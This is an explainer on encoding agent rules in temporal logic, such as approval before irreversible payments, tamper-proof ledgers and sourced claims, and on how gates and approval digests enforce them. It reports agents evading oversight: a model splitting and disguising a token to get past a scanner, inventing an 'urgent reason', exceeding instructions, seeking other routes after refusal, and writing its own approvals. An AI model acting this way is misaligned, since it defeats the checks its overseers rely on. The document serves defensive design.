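# Temporal-logic rules for AI agents: prior approval, unaltered records and sourced claims

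## How can a rule about an agent's behaviour be written as a formula?

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, for example to open files, send messages or move money. Many rules for agents concern the order of events, such as a rule that a manager must approve a payment before the money leaves the account. Temporal logic is the branch of logic that deals with what is true over time, and a rule written in its notation is exact enough for an ordinary program to check against a record of what the agent did.

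OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack but opened a public pull request on GitHub. The model had followed the instructions that came with the benchmark it was working on, which called for pull requests.

The Slack instruction can be written as the formula "at every point in the run, if the agent posts results, the destination is Slack". Writing it this way requires a record of the run, yes-or-no statements about the events in that record, and operators such as "at every point".

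### An invoice agent and its trace

Take a company whose agent pays supplier invoices, keeps the ledger and writes a monthly report. The company has three rules for it. A person approves each payment before the agent makes it. A ledger entry, once written, stays as it is. Every claim in the report points to a source. The trace, meaning the time-ordered record of the agent's events, might look like this on the last day of a month:

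| Position | Time | Event | What is true of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | The agent opens invoice 17, for 4,200 euros | read(17) |
| 2 | 09:01 | The agent asks the finance manager to approve it | asked(17) |
| 3 | 09:30 | The manager approves | approved(17) |
| 4 | 09:31 | The agent pays invoice 17 | pay(17) |
| 5 | 09:32 | The agent writes ledger entry L1 for that payment | write(L1), booked(17) |
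| 6 | 10:05 | The agent pays invoice 18 | pay(18) |
| 7 | 15:00 | The agent reads ledger entry L1 | read(L1) |
| 8 | 15:10 | The agent sends the report, with claim c1 ("we paid 4,200 euros on invoice 17") and a link to L1 | claim(c1), cites(c1, L1) |

Position 6 is the bad one. Nobody approved invoice 18, and no ledger entry follows.

The last column holds predicates, which are true-or-false statements about an event or its data. A program can check most of them directly from the log. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a rule language for agents that use tools, stores each step as a tool name, its arguments, its result and a position number. Its predicates test those fields, for instance whether a search call had a particular query, and users can add their own functions. In this scheme, pay(17) means that the tool is the payment tool and the invoice argument is 17.

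The meaning of "next" depends on the choice of which events get their own position. The table above gives approvals their own positions, but *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives positions only to the agent's own actions. It records tool results with the call that produced them and gives no position to inputs to the model. The manager's approval would presumably count as an input, so the next event after position 2 would be the payment.

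### The operators

A formula is true or false at each position in a run. A whole run satisfies a rule if the rule's formula is true at position 1. The signs ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if … then".

- G p (always): p holds here and at every later position. G ¬pay(18) is false at position 1, because of the payment at 6, and true at position 7.
- F p (eventually): p holds here or at some later position. F pay(17) is true at positions 1 to 4 and false from 5 on, when the payment lies in the past.
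- X p (next): there is a next position, and p holds there. X pay(17) is true at position 3 and nowhere else.
- p U q (until): q holds here or later, and p holds at every position from here up to that point. ¬pay(17) U approved(17) is true at position 1.
- p W q (until, if ever): either p U q is true, or p holds all the way. ¬pay(19) W approved(19) is true at position 1, since invoice 19 never comes up. With U in place of W it would be false.
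- once p: p holds here or held at some earlier position. once approved(17) is true from position 3 on.
- p since q: q holds here or held earlier, and p has held at every position after that, this one included. ¬pay(17) since approved(17) is true at position 3 and false from 4 on. In words: there is an approval for invoice 17 that the agent has not yet used.
- prev p: there is a previous position, and p held there. prev approved(17) is true at position 4 and nowhere else.

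A company that wrote its approval rule with U would require the manager to approve every invoice eventually, even fraudulent ones. If it used W instead, the manager could refuse. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a page of ready-made formulas, defines p W q as "G p, or p U q".

The approval rule for invoice 17 can be written in two equivalent ways. The forward form, ¬pay(17) W approved(17), is evaluated from the start of the trace. The backward form, G (pay(17) → once approved(17)), checks the history at each payment. The backward form suits a program that must decide at the moment of payment, because the check depends only on events up to that moment.

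These formulas all classify each run as compliant or non-compliant. They don't express what the agent is obliged or permitted to do, which is the subject of deontic logic.

### Where a trace ends

Amir Pnueli brought linear temporal logic (LTL), the logic of the forward-looking operators above, into computer science in 1977. Its traces are infinite, which suits an operating system better than an agent that finishes its task and stops. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) credits De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) with the finite-trace version. It notes that the two versions share a syntax, but the same formula can express a very different property on finite traces.

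Suppose the company wants the agent to reconcile the ledger with the bank statement again and again, and someone writes G F reconcile. On an infinite trace, this formula captures the intended rule, because it requires that at every point another reconciliation is still to come. On a finite trace, it requires only that the last event be a reconciliation, so an agent could comply by skipping the job all month and doing it once at the end. Nothing follows the last position, so F reconcile is true there only if that event is a reconciliation. If it is, F reconcile is also true at every earlier position.

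Position 8 has no next event, so X p and X ¬p are both false there. *LeanLTL* (2025) therefore distinguishes a strong next, which is false at the end of a finite trace, from a weak next, which is true there. Someone who writes the rule "after a payment, the next event is a ledger entry" has to choose between them, because a run that stops right after the payment violates the rule with strong next but complies with weak next.

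For an agent, someone also has to decide where the trace ends. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a company manual, ends the trace when the agent calls "done". That works for booking a trip, but an invoice agent runs month after month. If each morning starts a new trace, an approval from Monday evening is missing from Tuesday's trace, and `once approved(17)` is false even though the manager approved the invoice. A trace that covers the whole month has the opposite problem, because approvals that are weeks old still count.

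### Which invoice, and how long ago

Plain LTL has no variables. Its smallest parts are propositions such as *pay* and *approved*, so the formula ¬pay W approved does not distinguish between invoices. It is true on the trace above because no payment came before the approval at position 3, even though that approval was for invoice 17 and the payment at position 6 was for invoice 18.

First-order temporal logic adds variables and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is":

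for all x: ¬pay(x) W approved(x)

Now the rule splits into one formula per invoice. The formula for invoice 17 is true and the one for invoice 18 is false, so the whole rule correctly fails. Anand and colleagues have the same need in travel booking, where their manual requires a distance check before any booking and forbids flights under 500 km. A check of Toronto–Chicago must not count for Toronto–Montreal. If the formula didn't tie each result to its route, a single distance under 500 km would rule out every flight.

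Elkoussy and Perez extract a finite list of values for x from the trace, put each one into the formula and check the results separately. This method is simple, and it works if the list is complete. If the program that builds the list collects invoice numbers only from approval events, it will find invoice 17 but miss 18, and the rule will pass without 18 being checked.

Old approvals call for a clock. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) puts time limits on the operators, so that the company can demand an approval within the last 24 hours:

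for all x: G (pay(x) → once within the last 24 hours approved(x))

The payment of invoice 17 passes because it came one minute after the approval. If the agent had waited until the following week, plain *once* would still be true, but the timed version would be false. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a nearly identical rule as the typical one for agents, that an irreversible action on an object requires a prior approval for that object. It proposes MFOTL because others already maintain MonPoly, a program that checks MFOTL formulas.

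Some rules also constrain the arguments of a call, such as "Business class only for an urgent reason and when economy is full". Anand and colleagues handle these constraints with a separate solver for formulas over numbers and strings, alongside the LTL part.

### What a gate can block

The agent pays invoice 18 without approval at position 6. This breaks the approval rule, and nothing later in the run, such as an approval at position 9, can undo the breach. A rule of this kind is a safety property, which means that every breach can be detected from some finite initial part of the trace.

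Suppose the company adds a rule that every payment eventually gets a ledger entry, written G (pay(x) → F booked(x)) for all x. The payment for invoice 18 still has no entry at position 8, but this does not yet break the rule, because the agent could write one at position 9 or later. No finite beginning of an unbounded trace can refute the rule, so it is a liveness property.

(Usage in the literature on agents is looser. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of the field, define a safety property as any temporal-logic formula about the agent's plan, liveness included.)

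The distinction determines what a gate, a checking program between the agent and its tools, can do. When the agent proposes pay(18), the gate appends the call to the trace so far, evaluates the formula, finds the breach and holds the call back. Elkoussy and Perez do this for every rule that a partial trace can refute, and check the "eventually" rules only after the run ends. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) proves that if the trace complied before and the system issues a call, the longer trace also complies, which makes gating sound. If the system finds no compliant call after a set number of attempts, it returns an error call instead of an action.

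When a run has an end, a gate can partly enforce liveness rules too. "Open duty" is Anand and colleagues' term for an obligation that the agent has triggered but not yet met. Their system blocks the "done" call while any duty is open. In the example, the agent could not close the month while invoice 18 was missing from the ledger. Blocking alone can't ensure that the agent writes the entry, because the agent may keep proposing "done" forever, so their system also suggests a call that would make progress.

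They also block earlier than a simple gate would. A call counts as safe only if the run can still finish within the rules after it, so the system may stop a call that breaks no rule yet but leaves no compliant way to finish.

A deadline turns the ledger rule into a safety property. If the entry must follow within 24 hours and is still missing shortly after 10:05 the next morning, the breach is certain. But a gate still has no call to block, because the breach is a failure to act. A gate can prevent a breach only if the rule is a safety property and the breach is itself an action that passes through the gate.

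### Patterns for common rules

Few people can reliably write these formulas from scratch. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) gives the example of a lift that may arrive at a floor at most twice between the call and the opening of its doors. In LTL, this rule requires nested "untils" that are hard to read and even harder to write correctly. The paper provides a catalogue of templates to solve this problem. The user picks a pattern, such as absence (P never happens), precedence (S comes before any P) or response (every P leads to a later S), and then a scope, which is the part of the run where the pattern must hold. The scope can be the whole run, the part before or after some event, the part between two events, or the part from one event until another that may never happen.

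To test whether real specifications fit the patterns, they collected 555 from at least 35 sources, in fields from hardware protocols to avionics and databases. By their own classification, 511 (92 percent) fitted a pattern. They, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the 555, but these fitted a pattern less often than the rest, so including them did not inflate the figure. Response was by far the most common pattern, with 245 cases, compared with 85 for absence and 26 for precedence.

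The invoice agent's three rules need just absence and precedence. Here alter(e) means that an event changes or deletes ledger entry e.

| Rule | Pattern | Formula | On the trace above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Precedence | for all x: ¬pay(x) W approved(x) | False: invoice 18, position 6 |
| Unaltered records | Absence, after an event | for all e: G (write(e) → G ¬alter(e)) | True |
| Sourced claims | Precedence with data | for all c: G (claim(c) → there is s: cites(c, s) ∧ once read(s)) | True: c1 cites L1, which the agent read at position 7 |

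The sourcing rule is a precedence rule with an added condition. The agent must have read an item before it makes a claim, and the item it read must be the one the claim cites.

All three are safety properties, so a gate can in principle stop every breach before it happens. The ledger rule from the previous section, a response pattern, lacks this feature. An agent that pays nobody, writes nothing and claims nothing also satisfies all three rules. Dwyer and colleagues note that precedence doesn't pair events one to one. A single approval of invoice 17 would therefore cover two payments of it.

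Business-process researchers applied the same idea to event logs. DECLARE, which Pesic and colleagues introduced in 2007, describes a process by a set of temporal constraints on finite traces instead of prescribing each step as a flowchart would. *T-ILR* (2025) gives the example of chain response, a DECLARE pattern that requires b to occur at the next instant whenever a occurs, written G (a → X b). If a is payment and b is ledger entry, the agent complies for invoice 17 and fails for invoice 18. Elkoussy and Perez name DECLARE as the direct model for their own language. Moving from business processes to agents is a small step because an agent's tool calls are already an event log.

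In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023) had a language model translate English safety rules for a robot into LTL, asked experts to verify the result, and compiled the formulas into an automaton, a small state machine that follows the run step by step. When the robot's planner, also a language model, proposed a step that would break a rule, the automaton blocked it, and the planner received an explanation and tried again. "Never pick up phone" is an absence rule, and "don't go to bedside table before going to bookshelf" is a precedence rule written with W. But another example, "don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge", is written with U, which obliges the robot to put the fish in the fridge even if it never picks up the pie.

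### Why not just put the rule in the prompt?

In a simulated household with 20 tasks and one to five rules at a time, Yang and colleagues gave one agent the rules in its prompt and another the external check. The prompted agent followed the rules in 56 percent of runs. More careful English from the experts hardly helped, with the agent following the rules in 54 percent of runs in one set of tasks and 62 percent in the other. With expert-verified formulas outside the model, the agent followed the rules in 100 percent of runs in both sets, and with unverified translations it did so in 84 and 94 percent. On a real robot with up to ten rules, they report 34 percent for the prompt and 100 percent for the check, while both agents completed 98 percent of their tasks.

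The 100 percent score deserves little weight because the automaton that blocked the steps also defined what counted as a breach, so an agent behind it could hardly score lower. The more telling results are that the robot's task completion did not fall and that the prompt did so badly. But the model was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, now several generations old, and the robot had only two tasks.

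Newer models narrow the gap but don't close it. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, on procedures with up to 50 required tool calls. A check that blocked an offending call and sent a warning raised compliance for five of the seven, most of all for the weakest, while two strong models did slightly worse. The check let the call through if the agent repeated it. A stricter version, which ended the run after three breaches of the same rule, was the worst of the three settings for four models, because it cut off runs that might have recovered.

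A rule in a prompt is text, and the model weighs it against all the other text it has. In the Slack case, two instructions conflicted and the model followed the wrong one. A model may also forget the rule on long runs. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on such runs, and trained them specifically to improve this. The model also decides whether the rule applies. Anand and colleagues saw agents invent an "urgent reason" and then try to book business class, even though they had the travel manual.

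None of this can affect a formula outside the model, but it may affect the formula's predicates. Something has to decide whether an urgent reason exists, and in Anand and colleagues' system a second language model does part of this by turning the task description and the tool results into predicates. An external check also doesn't help if its predicate doesn't capture what the rule is meant to prevent. In another of OpenAI's cases, a scanner outside the model blocked a command because it contained an authentication token. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together at run time, so that the whole token never appeared in one place.

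## How is "a person must approve before an irreversible action" written?

The approval rule has two predicates that can miss their purpose just as the token scanner did. The predicate irreversible(x) picks out the actions that need a person, and approved(x) stands for that person's decision. With exec(x) for "the agent carries out action x", the simplest version is

G for all x: (exec(x) ∧ irreversible(x) → once approved(x))

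For a single irreversible action, this is the backward form of ¬exec W approved, and the two are equivalent. If the W formula is true at the start of a trace, then either the agent never acts, or an approval comes and the agent doesn't act before it, so *once approved* is true at every execution. Conversely, if *once approved* is true at every execution, the agent can't have acted before the first approval, because *once approved* is false there. If no approval ever comes, the agent never acts, for the same reason. In both cases, the W formula is true at the start of the trace.

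### Which action did the person approve?

How much one approval covers depends on what x stands for. If x is the invoice, an approval of invoice 17 doesn't cover invoice 18, but the agent can still pay the wrong amount:

approved(invoice 17) for 4,200 euros, pay 42,000 euros on invoice 17

To fix this, let x stand for the exact call, identified by a digest, which is a short code computed from the tool name and all the arguments. In practice, changing any argument produces a different digest. The approval for 4,200 euros and the payment of 42,000 then have different digests, so the formula is false. Similarly, under EU payment law, a customer's authentication becomes invalid if the amount or the payee changes. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) cites this rule as established practice.

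A digest covers only the data it is computed from. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, gives the example of an approval prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves any code in the script. A digest of the command alone would stay the same if the agent rewrote the script after approval.

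Circumstances can also change after a person approves a call, even if the call stays the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), which presents a system called EffectMatch, gives the example of a company that blocks a supplier after someone has approved payment of the supplier's invoice. EffectMatch includes the relevant state in the approval, so the old approval no longer authorises the payment.

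The person has to see what the digest covers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that the approval prompt show the tool, the item and the recipient as the monitor recorded them, because the agent's paraphrase may differ. It also recommends showing the combined effect of the action and the steps before it. A manager who approves two payments an hour apart may not notice that together they exceed the supplier's contract, and a formula that treats each x separately won't detect the excess either.

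### Single use, revocation and expiry

With x as a digest, the formula is still true on both of these traces:

approved(x), exec(x), exec(x)

approved(x), revoked(x), exec(x)

On the upper trace the agent pays twice on one approval, and on the lower one it pays after the manager has withdrawn the approval. Both become violations if the condition on exec(x) is

exec(x) → prev(¬(exec(x) ∨ revoked(x)) since approved(x))

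An approval must come before the execution, with no other execution or revocation in between. The operator prev is needed to check this condition at the position just before the execution, because ¬exec(x) is false at the execution itself. Without prev, a gate would block even a properly approved payment.

Under this formula, if the manager approves two equal instalments in advance, the first payment uses up both approvals because the instalments have the same digest. Including a request number in the digest solves this. The formula also assumes that all events happen in a single order. Two copies of an agent might check the same approval at the same moment and both find it unused, so EffectMatch marks the approval as used in one indivisible step before sending anything out.

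An unused approval still lasts forever, so the full rule adds the time limit from the metric rule in the previous section. With once[0,w] for "once within the last w", it reads:

for all x: G (exec(x) ∧ irreversible(x) → prev(¬(exec(x) ∨ revoked(x)) since approved(x)) ∧ once[0,w] approved(x))

*Maris* (2025), a system that enforces privacy rules among cooperating agents, uses the same operator to require a database query within the 3,600 seconds before an outreach message.

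Although each half of the rule mentions an approval separately, an old unused approval and a recent spent one can't satisfy the rule together. If approval a is unused and approval b is recent, whichever came later is both unused and recent, so it satisfies both halves by itself.

- If a came later, it is at least as recent as b, because time stamps never decrease along a trace. So a is also within the time limit.
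- If b came later, no execution or revocation has followed it, because none has followed a. So b is also unused.

Either way, the same approval meets both conditions. *Policy Monitoring in First-Order Temporal Logic* (Basin, Klaedtke and Müller) includes the requirement on time stamps in its definition of MFOTL. The argument also assumes that the approval and the execution have separate positions. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) explains that simultaneous events in MonPoly logs can share a position and then have no order. A fresh approval at the same position as the execution could then meet the time limit while an expired approval met the other condition.

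Attaching the time limit to *since* would shorten the rule, but the program would then measure the approval's age at the event before the payment, because *since* sits inside prev. If the manager approves on Monday and the next event in the log is the payment a week later, the previous event is the approval itself, so the program would measure an age of zero instead of a week.

### Who may approve, and through which channel?

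Basin, in *Policy Monitoring in First-order Temporal Logic*, a set of slides, describes an institute where employees publish reports. Someone must approve each report before publication, at most 10 days before, and that person must be the employee's manager. For the invoice agent, the company can replace approved(x) with

there is p: approved(p, x) ∧ manager(p) ∧ ¬once requested(p, x)

so that the approver is a manager who did not request the payment. The quantifier has to be "there is", since "for all" would require every manager to approve. The company also has to make the replacement in both halves of the rule. If it changed only the *since* half, a manager's unused approval from March and a clerk's approval from this morning would together let the payment through.

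This version checks whether p was a manager at the time of the approval. If p later leaves the company, the approval still counts unless the company treats the departure as a revocation.

The rule gives no protection if the agent can write approvals itself. An agent that writes approved(18) into the log and then pays invoice 18 satisfies the formula, because the formula is checked against the log. Approvals must therefore come through a channel the agent can't write to, such as a separate application that signs each decision with a key the agent doesn't have. The program that checks the rule must also ignore the agent's account of events. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which tests ways of tying approvals to effects, concludes that an agent's claim about where a call came from is not a reliable reason to skip the prompt.

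The agent must also be unable to bypass the check. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that before agents, the person who approved a change to a program usually held the login token that carried it out. Now the agent may hold the token while the person reviews the change elsewhere. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) therefore assumes that whoever holds the credentials forces every binding action through the control layer. It also assumes that every event relevant to the decision, including expiry, reaches the log before the action, and that nothing enters the log between the final check and the dispatch.

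In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier reads the session and decides whether approved(x) is true, in place of a human approver. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier isn't given the agent's own messages, because the agent could otherwise argue that the user had already agreed. It still let through 17 percent of 52 real actions that exceeded the agent's authority. In most of the misses that the developers examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated consent to something else as consent to this action. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR", which doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Approval binding fails here inside the predicate, so the formula would still evaluate to true.

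### What counts as irreversible?

A strict definition is that an action is irreversible if nothing the company can do by itself restores the earlier state.

| Action | What the company can do afterwards | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | Restore a backup, if one exists | Changes since the last backup are gone |
| Paying an invoice | Ask for a refund | The supplier may refuse or be insolvent |
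| Publishing a report | Take it down | People have read and copied it |
| Overwriting a draft with version history | Restore the old version | Nothing |

Sources disagree on whether a payment counts as irreversible. A refund is a compensation, a new action that offsets the old one. Arslan puts actions with a registered compensation in their own class, between reversible and irreversible, while *Runtime Control for AI Agents* puts compensable actions in the same column as reversible ones. In one of Arslan's tests, the system paid out five loans, hit an error in the next step and recovered all five. But the borrowers were invented, and a real borrower might have spent the money. For the invoice agent, the strict definition is safer, though it requires more approval prompts.

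Whether an action is irreversible also depends on the state of the system, so irreversible(x) needs that state as well as the call. The Git command `git reset --hard` is harmless in a clean project but destroys any uncommitted work. Claude Code's classifier now receives the project's current status before it classifies such a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

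Labels on tools are an easier substitute. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's supplier set a field called destructiveHint to indicate whether the tool may destroy data. The field is only a hint, and a client has no reason to rely on it if the supplier is untrusted. The label also applies to the whole tool, so a tool that runs shell commands has the same label whether it lists files or deletes them. Finally, the field separates destructive changes from additive ones, while the rule needs to separate irreversible actions from reversible ones. A payment adds a transaction and a publication adds a page, so an honest supplier could mark both as non-destructive.

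If a payment is mislabelled so that irreversible(x) is false, the rule is vacuously true and nobody is asked to approve the payment. A company can make unclassified actions need approval by writing exec(x) ∧ ¬reversible(x) in place of exec(x) ∧ irreversible(x). *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the same default as a sequence: block what a rule forbids, let through what a rule allows, and send the rest to a person. It classifies actions by possible damage as well as by reversibility, and warns that very fine classes become a burden to maintain.

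### Guarded Commits: the check holds the key

Bindschaedler and colleagues give the credential for the irreversible action to a separate program, the adapter, and keep it from the agent. Each decision goes into an append-only log together with the evidence that the reviewer saw. The adapter acts only if four conditions hold:

1. The run passed through an approval step that the plan requires on the path the run took.
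2. The decision was made under the version of the policy, and the state of the log, that the system fixed when the transaction began.
3. The item about to be executed has the digest recorded in the approval. If the reviewer edited the item, the record covers the original, the edit and the result.
4. If the decision reuses an older one or comes from an automatic rule, it has passed separate checks.

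Requiring an approval on every path to the action applies the precedence rule from the start of this section to a plan. The digest ties the approval to the action, and the adapter may use a decision only once per transaction. If the adapter retries after the outside service fails, it sends the same identifying key so that a service that supports such keys can recognise the repeat. In the formula, such a retry should count as part of the same exec(x).

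The fourth condition loosens the rule because a reused or automatic decision produces a new approval record. A formula that checks only for approved(x) is then true even though no person reviewed the request. A company that wants a person to approve every request needs a predicate that specifies approval by a person.

The team tested the plan checker on 999 synthetic plans with three kinds of planted fault, and it made no errors. They also rebuilt records from 271,035 public traces of code review, translation and writing assistance, and could reproduce the stored digest wherever a trace contained the approved item. These tests support the plan checking and record-keeping, but they don't show that the adapter would stop an agent from getting around it. The team didn't compare their method with an approval system in actual use. They note that coding agents often run with the user's credentials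 within reach, which lets them bypass the adapter.

Their experiment on reuse is more informative about single use. They replayed the traces and reused an earlier decision whenever the recorded context matched exactly.

| Type of work | Reviews skipped through reuse | Decisions that differed from the person's, out of all |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Translation | 16.8% | 5.3% |
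| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 27.6% |

For writing suggestions, roughly 38 percent of the reused decisions differed from what the person decided when the same context came up again. Some of these differences are probably a matter of taste, and the recorded context may have left out something relevant, but a person's earlier approval still predicted the next decision poorly. An automatic rule for supposedly low-risk translations did worse. In about 63 percent of the additional reviews it skipped, its decision differed from the person's.

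### Janus: the record comes before the payment

If the agent's process crashes just after the manager approves invoice 17 and the log is incomplete, the restarted agent may pay without an approval or pay twice. Arslan's system, Janus, writes the proposal, the answer and the resulting decision to a signed log before the action may run. It then recomputes every decision from that log, so a restarted process reaches the same result without requesting approval again.

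Arslan killed the coordinating process at every step of a set of scenarios, 144 times in one setup and 81 in another. The scenarios included approval by a second person and an attempt at self-approval, which the system refused. Each time, the resumed run ended the same way as an uninterrupted run.

Another test gave a language model 50 invented loan applications, with a limit of 5,000 euros per loan. A plain agent and an agent under Janus received the same model outputs. When the prompt included the limit, neither agent paid out a loan above it. When the prompt included the currency unit but only the external policy contained the limit, the model approved six loans above it. The plain agent paid out all six, and the agent under Janus paid out none.

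That result is weak evidence about human approval because no person took part in those runs. A fixed check of the amount made the refusals, and Arslan notes that a plain agent with the same three-line check would also have paid none. The test also exposed a weakness that matters more for the invoice agent. When Arslan replaced the model's judgement with a program that approved everything, Janus still paid a few loans whose declared amount was lower than the amount in the application. In one of them, the applicant had asked for 40,000 euros and the model, misled by text in the application, had declared 4,000. A digest ensures that the agent pays what it proposed, but not that the proposal matches the invoice. The manager can check that only with the invoice in view.

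Designing this test also uncovered a defect in Janus, which had passed all its own checks. The system tied an approval to an attempt at a step rather than to the content of the proposal, so an approval for 100 could count for 1,000,000. The audit missed this because it checked each decision only against the facts recorded with it, and those were consistent. The digest formula compares the approval with the execution, so it would have been false in such a case. Arslan's first fix was incomplete, and later reviews found related gaps, including one that let the system accept an answer as a person's when no person had given it. Arslan reports that all of these are now closed, but no one else has deployed Janus, so the evidence for the repaired version is still Arslan's own.

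### What if the agent never acts?

The approval rule, as noted earlier, is true if the agent pays nobody. It is also true if the agent dutifully asks and the manager never replies. The missing requirement is a response property:

for all x: G (requested(x) → F (approved(x) ∨ rejected(x)))

*SPECS Patterns*, a set of slides on the pattern catalogue, calls response a kind of converse of precedence. A rejection counts as an answer, so the formula doesn't pressure the manager to approve. The manager must reply, and a gate can't enforce that, but if a deadline replaces F, the company can pass an overdue request to a deputy.

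The agent also has duties, since it could fail to ask for approval, or ask and then not act on the answer. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) covers the second case by requiring the agent to complete every approved action within a fixed horizon, as long as the action is still authorised and feasible. If the manager approves one payment and rejects another, the agent must make the approved payment and not the rejected one. Making the rejected payment counts as a breach even if the agent reverses it later.

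This exposes another gap in the approval rule:

approved(x), rejected(x), exec(x)

If the company asks the manager again and the manager now refuses, the old approval is still unused and unrevoked, so the rule still allows the payment. A rejection therefore has to count as a revocation. The ban on rejected actions matters more once the agent has a duty to finish its work. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. The study also notes that agents look for other routes after a refusal.

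### Does a click show that anyone judged?

In the formulas, approved(x) is a fact about the log, and the log shows the same event whether a manager checks every figure or clicks "approve" without reading. The available measurements suggest that unread approvals are common. Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's earlier post. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent.

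A high approval rate alone proves little, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. In a more direct, controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, showed each a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts, so the figures may understate how often a finance manager would refuse. The decline within a session is harder to attribute to the setting.

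Other evidence supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Better code could explain some of this change. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 damage reports involved users who had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that didn't tell the user what the command would do.

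One reply is to ask less often, by requiring approval only for irreversible actions instead of for every command. In the tests for *Approve What, Exactly?*, designs that tied approvals to effects needed only 0.75 prompts per ordinary task on average, and the agents completed all 97 tasks, even though tight binding requires a new approval whenever an argument changes. Simulated approvers answered the prompts, so the result doesn't show how carefully people would respond to them.

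Another reply is to make approval prompts easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line. When Claude Code presents a whole plan instead, users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission prompts. People evidently do push back when they can judge what they are shown. But a plan to "pay this month's invoices" doesn't specify the amounts or accounts, so approving it can't replace approval of the exact payment. The invoice agent could present the month's payments as one list, with every amount and payee, and the digest could cover the whole list.

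The formula can also require that the interface showed the invoice to the approver before the click. That would exclude approvals given without the invoice on screen, but not approvals given without reading it. To check whether managers read the invoices, the company could occasionally insert false ones and count how many the managers reject, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

A harder objection to the rule is that a person may not be the best check. In the same experiment, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. Replacing the manager with such a classifier would break the rule as written, even if it stopped more bad payments. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, and its classifier was built for coding commands, so the 89 percent figure doesn't measure how well it would screen invoices.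 A company could use both by having the classifier screen each payment before the manager sees it. The approval formula would stay the same, and the manager would have fewer bad requests to catch.

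## How is "records must not be altered" written?

Even if the agent can't write its own approvals, someone could hide a breach of the approval rule by editing the log later. Suppose the agent pays invoice 18 at 10:05 without approval, and someone later inserts an approval marked 10:00. An auditor who evaluates the formula at the end of the month will find no breach. The company's second rule, that a ledger entry must not change once written, therefore has to cover the log as well as the ledger.

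### Three formulas for the ledger

The absence pattern already gave one version of the rule, which forbids events. With created(r) for an event that writes record r and altered(r) for one that changes or deletes it, the event rule is

G for all r: (created(r) → X G ¬altered(r))

The rule needs X, which the earlier version lacked, because writing an entry also changes the ledger. Without X, a program that sets altered(L1) to true whenever the stored content of L1 changes would report a breach when L1 is first written. On a finite trace, X has to be the weak next, or a month that ended with a ledger entry would break the rule even though nobody had changed the entry. When the agent proposes a change, a gate can use the equivalent backward form, G for all r: (altered(r) → ¬prev once created(r)).

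The state rule ignores events and compares contents, again with the weak next:

G for all r, v: (content(r) = v → X content(r) = v)

The rule requires a record's content at each position to be the same at the next position. By induction, the content never changes once the record is written. For example, if the agent writes L1 with content v at position 5, L1 must still have content v at position 6, and therefore at position 7 and every later position.

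- At position 5, the content is v.
- If the content is v at some position n from 5 on, and a next position exists, the rule makes it v at n + 1.

So the content is v at position 5 and every later position. A monitor only has to compare neighbouring snapshots. Deleting a record also breaks the rule, because a deleted record no longer has content v.

The prefix rule treats the whole ledger as a list. TLA+, a specification language, writes log′ for the value of log after a step:

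□[there is s: log′ = log ∘ s]_log

Here □ is TLA+'s sign for G, ∘ joins two lists, and the subscript exempts steps that leave the log unchanged. A step may change the log only by adding entries at the end. A prefix of a list's prefix is also a prefix of that list, so by the same induction, every version of the log appears unchanged at the start of every later version.

The three rules give different results for several kinds of tampering. In the table, we assume the event rule is checked against the agent's tool calls, and the other two against hourly snapshots of the ledger.

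| What happens | Event rule | State rule | Prefix rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent calls the edit tool and turns L1's 4,200 euros into 2,400 | False | False | False |
| The agent calls the write tool again for L1, with a new amount | True, if altered covers only the edit and delete tools | False | False |
| Someone changes L1 directly in the database | True | False | False |
| The agent edits L1 and restores it before the next snapshot | False | True | True |
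| The agent inserts a backdated entry ahead of L1 | True | True | False |
| The agent never books the payment of invoice 18 | True | True | True |

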